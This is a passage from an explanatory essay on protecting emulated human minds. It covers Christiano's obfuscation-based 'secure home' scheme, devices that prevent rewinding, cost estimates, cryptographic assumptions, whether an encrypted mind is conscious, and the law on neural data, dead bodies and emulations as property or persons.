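In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed replacing the friend with a program that nobody can look inside. The scheme relies on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can extract its secrets. Christiano treated the scheme as a fun cryptography problem rather than a serious plan, but it remains the most detailed answer to Witham's question.

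Buterin (2026) explains in *Obfuscation* that a 2001 proof ruled out perfect obfuscation, in which someone holding a program's code could learn nothing from it beyond the program's answers. Cryptographers now aim for indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

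Christiano's scheme has three steps:

1. Write a simple virtual home for the emulated person. It gives them private storage and control over their surroundings, their simulated body and, as far as possible, their own mental state. They can ignore messages from outside, and they can pause themselves for as long as they like.
2. Obfuscate the person and the home together.
3. Hand out the obfuscated version and destroy every unprotected copy.

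If the lock covered only the brain, the operator would control everything the person sensed. If it also covers the person's virtual home, the operator can send a threatening message but can't make the person feel pain, because the home controls how messages become sights, sounds and sensations. The home could use terabytes of memory without adding much to the cost of the brain.

Obfuscation works on calculations of fixed length, and a person's life has no fixed length. Christiano therefore obfuscates a controller, a small program that moves the person forward one step at a time. Without any protection, each step would be

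(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Here C is the program for the person and the home, and S[t] is their combined state. The controller contains a secret key and does the following:

- It receives an encrypted state and an input from the operator.
- It checks the state's digital signature, which only the secret key could have produced.
- It decrypts the state and calculates the next one.
- It encrypts and signs the new state, then gives it to the operator with any message from the person.

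The operator stores the encrypted state between steps but can't read it. Changing even one bit would invalidate the signature, so the operator could only run the person unaltered or not run them at all. The operator couldn't edit memories, turn up pain, or adjust the person until they made the choices the operator liked, as Emma's makers did with her.

### Why software can't stop rewinding

The operator can still rewind the person by loading an encrypted state saved earlier, or start a thousand copies from it. The controller can't detect the reuse, because the state's signature is still valid and the controller has no memory of its own. Buterin points out that obfuscating a program never prevents people from copying it.

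A program can't by itself stop a recipient from running it more than once, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in his 2022 article *One-Time Programs*. Even if the program marks itself as used, the recipient can wipe the computer, reinstall the original and run it again. Preventing this requires something outside the program that the recipient can't reset.

Christiano's simplest solution is a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret key and a counter. When the operator wants to send a message, the device signs it together with the current count, then adds one to the count. The controller accepts a message only if its count matches the emulated person's next step.

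Suppose the person is at step 57. The device signs "Good morning" with the number 57 and moves on to 58. If the operator goes back to the saved state and tries a different greeting, the device signs it with 58, and the controller rejects it because the saved state is still at step 57. A second copy needs another device, which the person has to approve. A trusted organisation could do the device's job instead, if the emulated person could wait for the organisation's reply before receiving each message.

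The operator can still replay exactly the same messages, because their signatures stay valid. This wouldn't help an interrogator, but a sadist could repeat somebody's worst hour, and if each replay produces its own experience, the person would suffer every time.

A public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, could also replace the device. Buterin suggests combining blockchains with obfuscation for programs that need a single history. The controller would accept a message only with proof that the blockchain listed it as the person's next step, so each message would have to wait until the network recorded it. An attacker might try to forge a private version of the blockchain, so the controller would need a reliable way to recognise the real one.

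A still simpler device, which cryptographers call a one-time memory, holds two secrets and can reveal either one, but never both. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed using such devices for one-time programs in 2008. As far as Green knew in 2022, nobody had built one.

In Christiano's version, the operator must send each message with the names of 100 fresh devices for the following step. The controller puts the message and names through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable string, here 100 bits long. Each bit determines which secret the operator must reveal from the matching device, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. If the operator rewinds and sends a different message, the string will almost always be different, so the operator will need secrets that the devices have already withheld for good.

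One hundred devices per message looks like too few. If the hash function is public, an operator could search in advance for two messages that give the same string. That would take about 2^50 (10^15) attempts, which is feasible for a large computer. Using 256 devices would raise the number of attempts to 2^128. Each device also works only once, so a person who received one message a second would use 3.2 billion a year even at 100 per message.

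Green's team looked for a substitute in ordinary phones, which contain "lockboxes" that erase a key after too many wrong passwords. In the basic scheme, one secret goes in a lockbox with the password 0 and the other in a lockbox with the password 1. The lockboxes are shuffled, and each allows one guess. An honest user enters the same digit in both, which opens one and erases the secret in the other. A cheater whose first guess is right can enter the other digit in the second lockbox and get both secrets, which works half the time. The team uses larger sets of lockboxes to make cheating much less likely to work.

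Christiano's most speculative idea needs no trusted manufacturer. A small quantum computer would hold a secret in a quantum state, which physics prevents anyone from copying. Before each step, the controller would make the quantum computer change the secret irreversibly and prove that it had done so. The old secret would no longer exist, so the operator couldn't return to the earlier step.

The idea relies on mathematical functions that give the same output for two different inputs. A quantum computer can hold a combination of both inputs, but measuring it reveals only one, and finding both is extremely hard. Christiano thought something like this was at least 85 percent likely to work, though it needed new ideas. It would fail against an attacker whose quantum computer could run the whole person and home, because the attacker could undo the process.

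### What the lock would cost

Christiano guessed in 2021 that obfuscating an entire person would make them run about 10 billion times slower, so one second of their life would take about 317 years on the same hardware. He suggested obfuscating only the small controller and running the brain under homomorphic encryption, which he thought might eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than normal.

Christiano hoped to reduce the slowdown further by having ordinary computers do most of the computation and the controller check proofs that they had done it correctly. He didn't know how fast this could get, but he could imagine it causing a slowdown closer to 2 times than 100 times. The operator already knows that the program is a brain, so the encryption has to hide only that brain's state, and a method designed for this might add another factor of two. He wouldn't be surprised if the total slowdown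 fell to 2 times, but he also thought 10 or 10,000 times quite plausible.

If cost rises in proportion to the slowdown, these guesses have very different effects on the $40,000 an hour that an unprotected emulation might cost today:

| Slowdown | Cost of one hour of the person's life |
|---|---|
| 2 | $80,000 |
| 10 | $400,000 |
| 1,000 | $40 million |
| 10,000 | $400 million |
| 10 billion | $400 trillion |

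The last figure is more than three times the world's annual economic output.

That $40,000 also depends on skipping quiet synapses, which an encrypted emulation probably couldn't do, because it would show the operator which neurons were firing. Without that shortcut, the emulation would need about nine million H100 chips instead of 20,000. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $18 million an hour, before any slowdown from encryption. Updating the synapses less often would reduce this, but losing the shortcut could still add more to the cost than a twofold slowdown from encryption.

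Homomorphic encryption is now practical for small jobs. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes Google software that converts an ordinary program into one that works directly on encrypted data. The four main examples are small machine learning models, far smaller than a human brain.

Anthropic's lattice result also affects the methods that might make an encrypted emulation practical to run. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin says the efficient types of homomorphic encryption rely on structured lattices, while a very inefficient type called GSW does not. Someone who needs to protect an emulation for a long time might therefore have to choose between speed and confidence that the encryption will last.

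Obfuscation is much further from practical use. Buterin calls the run times of the best-understood schemes "galactic". They grow faster than the tenth power of the security setting, so doubling that setting makes a program over 1,000 times slower. Running one of these schemes would take longer than the universe has existed.

A newer design, diamond iO, is faster but still too slow to be feasible. It runs a program under homomorphic encryption and lets the user decrypt the answer only after doing the right computation. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, calls its run time "planetary" and warns that the design depends on less tested assumptions.

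Buterin hopes that obfuscated programs will eventually run in a day on a powerful graphics chip, which would be fast enough for many uses but not for a secure home. If the controller took a day to run and had to run once for every second of the person's life, one year of that life would take 86,400 years. Running it once for each day of their life would solve that, but a conversation would then be more like exchanging letters.

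### Do the mathematical assumptions still hold?

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables. The hypothesis said that every method of solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's main cost as

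2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

This result does bear on an assumption behind obfuscation. The construction in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) depends on four problems being hard, one of which is telling the output of a very simple random-number generator from real randomness. Each output bit depends on only a few of the generator's n secret bits, so recovering the secret is the kind of puzzle that the new algorithm speeds up.

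But obfuscation does not need that problem to be as hard as the hypothesis said. It needs only that any attack take at least 2^(n^ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. If ε is one half and n is a million, for example, the minimum is 2^1,000 steps. The exponent in the new algorithm, ignoring its unknown constant, is about 970,000, so the algorithm is much too slow to break the assumption.

The new algorithm doesn't help against the other three assumptions either. Turning a different problem into 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the algorithm loses its advantage. Lance Fortnow writes in his Computational Complexity article that speeding up every problem of this general class would take a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* also reports that the discovery doesn't directly break existing encryption.

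Quantum computers are a more serious threat. A large one could break another of the four assumptions, which involves the same kind of mathematics as older public-key encryption. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) describe whether quantum-safe obfuscation exists as the main open question in the field. All the lattice-based candidates need new assumptions, and researchers have already broken many of those. Because an emulated person might need the lock to hold for centuries, these weaknesses are a good reason not to trust any current design.

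Working obfuscation software has also failed. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is a first-hand account of defeating an obfuscated program with a cash prize for breaking it.

### Getting around the lock

Someone who holds the trusted device could try to open it or reset its counter instead of breaking the cryptography. Green notes that researchers keep breaking SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from a computer's owner. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used less than $1,000 of equipment to watch a server's memory and extract keys from secure systems made by Intel and AMD. A device that only counts and signs should be easier to protect than a whole processor, but its operator could attack it as often as they liked for years.

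Attackers could also exploit mistakes in the home's software. Christiano warns that an attacker could try trillions of malicious messages to find one that makes the home release its code. Machine-checked proofs can rule out whole classes of mistakes, and language models now make such proofs much easier to write. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* predicts that proofs and AI together will make hacking prohibitively hard. That seems plausible for a small, simple home, but a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and attackers have AI too.

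Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, shows how suddenly confidence in a security method can fall. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says that HAWK was partway through evaluation as a future standard when AI helped to halve its bits of security. A drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, and its designers could respond. But if the lock on an emulated person failed that way, a thief might already have the emulation.

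No software can prevent the person inside from making a bad decision. Christiano accepts that an operator might persuade him to reveal his own code, especially if they could rewind him and try again. He could build the home so that he had no access to the code. Even then, an operator could train an ordinary AI model on recordings of his conversations and practise on it. The model might be accurate enough to show which lies he was likely to believe.

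Copies made before the lock was applied are even harder to deal with. Someone has to make an unprotected emulation before anyone can obfuscate it. Christiano says only that he would "hopefully" destroy such copies, and nobody can prove that a file no longer exists. A thief with the original scan could ignore the controller, the counter and the home. With the quantum scheme, a thief with a copy made before the person set up their secret could start many copies and set up a new secret for each.

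The lock also doesn't stop an operator from killing an emulated person by deleting them or never running them again. Protection against rewinding makes deletion harder to undo. Restoring a backup from last year is a form of rewinding, so the controller would reject any new message. The backup could catch up only by receiving every signed message from the missing year, in order, and the operator who deleted the person would probably have the only record of those messages.

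The person could authorise trustees to approve a restart from a backup after a disaster. The person would then lose everything that had happened to them since the backup. Corrupt trustees could also use this power to rewind the person at will, and any other rule that allows a backup to be restored could be misused too.

An operator could also cut the person off from everyone outside. The person would still have the home and could pause themselves, but staying awake there might amount to solitary confinement. Friends could visit only if the operator relayed messages between their homes.

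Still, an employer or interrogator gains nothing from an emulated person who pauses, so a working lock would remove most of the reason to steal one. Christiano expects the method to become cheap enough for some people but probably never for most, and hopes the rest will be safe for other reasons. The simplest alternative is to own the computer that runs you and keep it somewhere safe.

### Would an encrypted mind be conscious?

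If you gave a company your encrypted brain state, it could run the emulation for a year under homomorphic encryption and send back the result, still encrypted. Once you decrypted it, the emulated person would remember a year of life. Nobody inspecting the computer's memory during that year could have found any of the person's thoughts or feelings.

The functionalist answer is probably that the person was conscious all along. If D stands for decryption and X(t) for the encrypted state, then

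D(X(t+1)) = f(I(t), D(X(t)))

where f is the rule the original brain follows and I(t) is its input, once decrypted. The encrypted states therefore follow the same rule as the brain under different labels. The definition of emulation already allows for relabelled states, and encryption is only a very complicated relabelling.

Nearly all the structure of an encrypted emulation must be in the computation rather than the key, because the key is tiny compared with a petabyte of brain contents and works whatever happens to the person. One objection is that complicated enough labels would turn anything into a mind, since someone could match the random movements of atoms in a rock to the states of a brain, one by one, and claim that the rock was thinking. Unlike the key, that list of labels would have to contain the person's whole life, and it would be useless for predicting what the person would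 do next.

Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time also suggests that an encrypted emulation would be conscious. Surgeons could replace one neuron with an encrypted model that decrypted its signals only where it met the rest of the brain. They could then expand the encrypted region until it covered the whole brain. The person would behave normally throughout, so anyone who thinks ordinary artificial neurons would preserve consciousness needs a reason why encrypted ones wouldn't.

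According to integrated information theory, an emulation on ordinary chips would not have the person's experiences, whether or not it is encrypted. Someone who thinks minds need living tissue would agree.

The year of memories can't show whether the emulation was conscious, because the computation would have produced them either way. Losing the key wouldn't stop the computation, so if functionalists are right, a company could keep running a fully conscious person whom nobody could ever speak to again.

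## What does the law protect?

Some governments now protect recordings from a living person's brain. Most of that protection ends at death, before anyone could make a full scan. No country gives an emulated person any rights.

### What devices can read from a living brain

Implants give the best results. Surgeons place small grids of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech, and software turns the signals into text while the person tries to talk. Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) describes a man who used such an implant at home for almost two years. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. In structured tests, the system, which has a vocabulary of over 125,000 words, got more than 99 percent of words right. In daily use, 92 percent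 of his sentences were at least mostly correct.

He was trying to be understood, which makes decoding much easier. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar implants could pick up words that people only imagine saying. In four people with paralysis, imagined words produced a weaker version of the same activity as attempted speech. When three of them imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary and two participants, it got 26 to 54 percent wrong.

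The researchers also looked for thoughts they hadn't asked participants to produce. They asked two people to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them how, and the decoder picked up rising numbers. But when participants simply thought about something, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase.

The team tried using a password to keep private thoughts private. The decoder stayed off until the participant thought of a particular keyword, and the system correctly detected whether she had done so 98.75 percent of the time. Only one person tested it. The password keeps a device from revealing something its user never meant to say, but whoever controls the software could remove the password.

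Scanners outside the head decode language less accurately. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's faint magnetic fields. Nine people each typed sentences for ten hours, and the decoding software got 39 percent of the words wrong on average. For the best participant, half the sentences had at most one wrong word. The news site The Decoder points out that these were healthy volunteers making real typing movements, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method would work on someone who sits still and refuses to cooperate.

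Consumer headsets detect the brain's electrical activity through the skull, a method called EEG. Employers mostly use them to look for tiredness or wandering attention, according to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026). Truck drivers and miners wear Hitachi's SmartCap headbands, and a Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home after warnings from sensors in their hats. Claims that EEG can read whole sentences deserve suspicion. In 2024, Jo, Yang and colleagues fed random noise to published EEG-to-text models, which scored about as well as they did on real recordings.

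Even the good results are hard to compare. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, note that "decoding" can mean choosing from a list of candidates, writing out the exact words or recovering only the gist.

All of this is far from the full contents of a brain. Kunz's participants had 256 to 384 electrodes each, in brains with about 86 billion neurons. The man with ALS communicated almost 2 million words, and a list of his brain's connections and their strengths would hold roughly 375 million times as much information as those words. The raw voltages take up far more space than the words, but they repeatedly measure the same small patches of brain. A decoder follows what someone is saying or thinking at that moment and can't retrieve a memory they aren't using.

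Recordings still matter for copying, because neuroscientists thought an emulation was more likely to work if researchers could calibrate it with recordings from the same animal. Recordings also last, and Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on neural data, asked in The Colorado Sun (2025) what people will be able to read in five years from data that companies collect today. Anyone can already download the recordings used in the inner-speech study from a public website. That seems harmless for now, and the participants agreed to take part in the research, but no court could get every downloaded copy back.

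### Chile's headset case

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. The amendment requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. Emotiv kept his recordings on its own servers, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence. An appeal court rejected his complaint, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour. Emotiv had argued that it used only anonymous data and that he had accepted its terms. The judges held that Emotiv needed his specific consent to use his data for research, ordered it to delete the data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

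So a court can make a foreign company give up someone's neural data, at least when the person is alive to sue and the company wants to sell in that country. The amendment probably would not cover a scan of a dead brain. A brain's wiring is partly a result of its past activity, but a map of that wiring is only loosely "information that comes from brain activity".

### The word "activity" in American law

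At least six American states have added neural data to their privacy laws. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four definitions, and *From Maple to Mind Taps* (Cooley, 2026) covers Vermont's. Most of the definitions exclude a scan of a dead brain.

| State | In force | What the definition covers | Scan of a dead brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | "neural properties, compositions, or activities", if used for identification | Only if used to identify someone |
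| California | January 2025 | Measured activity of the whole nervous system | No |
| Montana | October 2025 | Measured activity, output of "neurotechnologies", or data "associated with neural activity" | Arguable |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measured activity of the brain and spinal cord | No |
| Vermont | January 2028 | The same as Connecticut | No |

California's version, for example, covers information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system". That includes ten minutes of drowsiness recorded by a headband, but not a complete map of somebody's memories taken from their dead brain, which has no activity to measure. A running emulation does have activity, but the law would cover measurements of it only if a court accepted that a data centre was the person's nervous system.

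Colorado's wider category, "biological data", could include a map of the brain's structure. But it applies only when someone uses the data to identify a person, and people who scan a brain usually already know whose it is. One could also argue that Montana's phrase, data "associated with neural activity", covers such a map. But the Montana law's duties apply only to businesses that sell consumer genetic tests or handle genetic data, so a scanning company might avoid them by not handling genetic data.

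The newer laws are fairly strict for living people. In Vermont, a company will need consent to process neural data and separate consent to sell the data, and may use the data only as "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it collected them for. Cooley thinks it is unclear whether a company could use customers' data to train its own AI, and the same doubt would apply to building models of their brains. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a customer can't sue.

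Delaware followed in September 2026 with amendments to its Personal Data Privacy Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may sell sensitive data only if the customer has agreed and the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* adds that inferences also count as sensitive data when they reveal something in a sensitive category. The changes take effect in January 2027.

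A California law bars employers from collecting workers' neural data with AI tools. According to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026), the law exempts tools that ensure safety, and the maximum penalty is $500 per violation. The exemption may well let employers keep using headbands that monitor fatigue.

Vermont's second law, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity", but it has no penalties. It requires an advisory council to propose further protections and definitions by January 2027. Adding the word "structure" to one of those definitions would close much of the gap in legal protection.

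### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law on neural data. Medical privacy rules cover recordings that hospitals make, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that most consumer devices fall outside them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive companies, but only case by case, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*.

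The *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, known as the MIND Act, would order the commission to study the subject for a year and recommend rules. Three Democratic senators introduced it in September 2025, and Congress hasn't passed it. It comes closer to addressing emulation than any of the state laws, because it calls for standards for "computational models of the brain" and suggests separate consent for using neural data to build or run them. Its definition of neurotechnology includes tools for studying the nervous system's structure, but its definition of neural data mentions only activity, so it might not cover a model built from the wiring of a dead person's brain.

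Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would replace state data privacy laws with one national standard (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its supporters want to spare companies from following twenty or more different sets of rules.

### Europe and the international standards

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no category for neural data, but it protects any information about an identifiable living person and sets stricter conditions for data about health. If someone found a way to map a living brain, the regulation would almost certainly cover the map. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

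International standards also cover the brain's structure as well as its activity. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined personal brain data as "data relating to the functioning or structure of the human brain" of an identifiable individual. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, treats information about the nervous system's structure as neural data. It calls for informed consent and limits on the use of neurotechnology at work. Neither document is legally binding, but governments often copy such definitions into laws.

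### Privacy after death

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover dead people's data, but its preamble lets each member country make its own rules for it. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, which would expire long before anyone could run a brain scan made today. France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data.

A scan of a dead man's brain also contains what he knew about his wife and colleagues. While they are alive, they could argue that the scan is partly their personal data. The argument would be weak while nobody could read those memories, but much stronger once someone could run the scan as an emulation and question it about them.

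American medical privacy rules last longer, protecting a patient's records for 50 years after death. But they apply only to hospitals, insurers and similar organizations, and probably don't cover a preservation company that never bills an insurer.

### Who decides what happens to a body

Under the common law of England and most American states, nobody owns a corpse. An English court held in 1882 that a man's instructions for his own body didn't bind his executors, and that is still broadly the rule in England. Many American states now let people leave binding directions or appoint someone to decide. Elsewhere, a person who asks for cremation relies mostly on the goodwill of whoever arranges the funeral.

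In 2016 a 14-year-old English girl dying of cancer asked the High Court to let her mother arrange the cryonic preservation of her body, which her father had opposed. The judge said he couldn't make her wishes binding after her death, but he could settle the dispute between her parents, and he gave the decision to her mother. A company in the United States now stores her body.

The law gives much firmer backing to people who donate their bodies for research. Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets an adult donate their body or parts of it and stops relatives from overruling the gift. Cryonics companies use these laws to take custody of their members' bodies.

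Orville Richardson, an Iowan who had signed up with Alcor, died in February 2009, and his brother and sister buried him. Alcor sued. In May 2010 an appeal court ruled that he had made a valid gift of his body and that his siblings had to let Alcor dig him up. By then he had been dead for 15 months, so there can't have been much of his brain left to preserve.

People who don't want to be copied can also use the uniform act, under which a signed refusal bars anyone else from donating their body. Without one, a spouse or adult children can give the body to researchers. A signed refusal is probably the most useful legal protection available to an American who fears being copied. But it covers only donation, and might not stop relatives from paying a company to preserve the brain as a way of laying the person to rest.

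Some places restrict preservation itself. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2006 that a family couldn't keep dead relatives in a freezer, because French law allowed only burial or cremation. British Columbia bars companies from selling cryonic storage on the expectation of revival.

### Autopsies and kept brains

A coroner or medical examiner can order an autopsy after a sudden or suspicious death, whatever the dead person wanted. This worries people who hope to have their brains preserved, since the delay and dissection can ruin a brain. Several American states let people sign a religious objection in advance, but officials can override it, for example if they suspect murder.

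Tissue that a family thinks it has buried can also stay in storage after an autopsy. In 2000 Elaine Isaacs discovered that researchers had received her husband's brain after his death in 1987 without anyone asking her. The British inquiry that followed found that pathologists had kept thousands of brains, often without relatives' knowledge. The case shows how long a routine breach of consent can go unnoticed, although the pathologists weren't trying to copy anyone and the tissue would have been very poor material for it.

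Partly in response, Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act in 2004. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, anyone who stores a dead person's tissue for research without consent can go to prison for up to three years. The act also makes it a crime throughout the United Kingdom to hold human tissue intending to analyse its DNA without consent, except for purposes such as medical treatment and criminal investigations. The act is unusual in protecting the information in tissue as well as the tissue itself. Parliament could create a similar offence for reading the brain's wiring without consent.

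### The status of a preserved patient

Cryonics companies refer to the people they store as "patients", but those people are legally dead. Someone who smashed a preserved brain might face charges for mistreating a corpse or damaging property, but could not be charged with murder.

The property charge depends on an exception recognized by courts in England and Australia, which have held that a body part can become property if someone has applied skill to it. In 1998 an English court upheld an artist's conviction for stealing anatomical specimens from the Royal College of Surgeons. Two years earlier, another had held that a hospital didn't turn a woman's brain into property by fixing it in paraffin after her autopsy, so her family couldn't sue the hospital for disposing of it. A brain that a company had carefully prepared for long-term storage looks more like the college's specimens. If courts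 treated it the same way, the law would protect it from theft, but it would belong to the company.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Our Vision* proposes giving preserved people many of the rights of living patients who are unconscious for a long time, including protection from removal from storage when the money runs out. They could keep assets in trust and refuse revival in circumstances they had listed beforehand, which would give legal force to the out-clauses that some people want in their contracts. No government has adopted any of this. *Designing a product that is "100 percent fatal"*, by lawyers at Slaughter and May, observes that companies like Nectome often work in areas that are "mostly or completely unregulated".

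Once somebody scans the brain, rules about bodies help even less, because the scan is a file rather than tissue. A court could order a laboratory to return every slice of a brain to the family but let it keep the scan.

### Emulations as property

No statute mentions emulated people, so a court would have to apply the law on computers, files and contracts to them. The company that owned the machines would decide when to run them. Anyone who broke in and copied an emulated person would commit a crime, but the legal victim would be the company rather than the person copied.

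Copyright might not cover a brain scan. In 2008 an American appeal court refused to protect exact digital models of Toyota cars because the modellers had added nothing original, and an exact map of a brain seems to have the same problem. The software that runs the scan would qualify for copyright, and European law gives some protection to databases that were expensive to compile. A company that kept its scan secret could also use trade-secret law. These rights would all help the company stop competitors from copying a person, without helping that person stop the company.

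Something similar has already happened with human cells, although cells can't feel anything. In 1951 doctors took tumour cells from Henrietta Lacks without asking her, and laboratories around the world have grown and sold them ever since. Her estate sued the company Thermo Fisher and settled in 2023, more than 70 years after the cells were taken, so no court decided what the company owed her.

Contracts would protect a volunteer who negotiated well before the scan. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it wouldn't protect against someone who stole the scan, and an emulated person couldn't sue to enforce it. A contract might also make things worse. If a volunteer agreed to let a company run a thousand copies without rest, those copies would have no legal way to object.

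Laws against impersonation would stop a few abuses. California lets heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years, and has extended this to realistic digital replicas of performers. A company that put an emulated actor in a film without permission could lose in court, but it probably wouldn't lose for making the same emulation answer customers' emails under another name.

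### Emulations as persons

Bans on slavery and torture may not protect an emulated person, because courts apply them to human beings. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was keeping five orcas as slaves, ruling that the Thirteenth Amendment covers only humans. An emulated person would have a better case than an orca, because they would remember a human life and, if their owner let them speak to a lawyer, could argue the point themselves.

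In a mock hearing at a 2003 conference, the lawyer Martine Rothblatt argued for a fictional computer that wanted to stop its owner from switching it off. The audience sided with the computer, but the mock judge set their decision aside and said the question belonged to the legislature.

Legislatures can create legal persons. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River the same status in 2017. That year the European Parliament suggested studying a form of "electronic personhood" for advanced robots, mainly to settle who pays when they cause damage, but the European Commission didn't take it up. The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have instead passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a person. Legislators didn't have copied humans in mind, but a court might well apply these laws to them, especially where the ban also covers inanimate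 objects.

Full legal personhood would be awkward to apply to emulations. If an emulated woman is legally the same person as the original, she might reclaim her house from her children, and a thousand copies of her might each claim a vote. Lawmakers could avoid these problems by starting with protection from cruelty, as they did with animals. Such a law would fit Sandberg's proposal that researchers should treat an emulation as having whatever mental life the original had. Current rules on animal experiments cover only living animals, so an emulated mouse has no protection either.

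### Enforcement across decades and borders

A law on emulations would be fairly easy to enforce for the first few decades, because early emulations would have to run in large data centres that inspectors could visit. If computing prices kept halving every two and a half years, people could run emulations at home in about four decades. A ban would then work about as well as the bans on images of child abuse, which still circulate even though nearly every country has made them illegal and the police catch many offenders.

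Someone also has to bring the case. The dead can't, executors finish their work within a few years, and an emulated person may have no contact with the outside world. A trust could partly solve this problem, because some American states let trusts last for centuries and cryonics customers already use them to hold money for their revival. A trustee with money and clear instructions could sue a storage company in 2090. But the trustee would first have to find out about the abuse, which could be difficult because copying a file leaves the original in place.

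Laws protecting brain scans are harder to enforce across borders. Countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, so an exploiter could move a scan to a country with no law on the subject. Unlike Emotiv, which had customers to lose in Chile, a criminal running a stolen scan would have none.

Governments are the hardest to restrain by law, and at first they would be among the few organisations able to afford an emulation. They tend to write exceptions for themselves. European data protection law doesn't apply to national security, and California's new workplace law has an exception for some defence work. An intelligence agency might be able to question an emulated person without breaking any law, and if a law did forbid it, the legislature could change that law.
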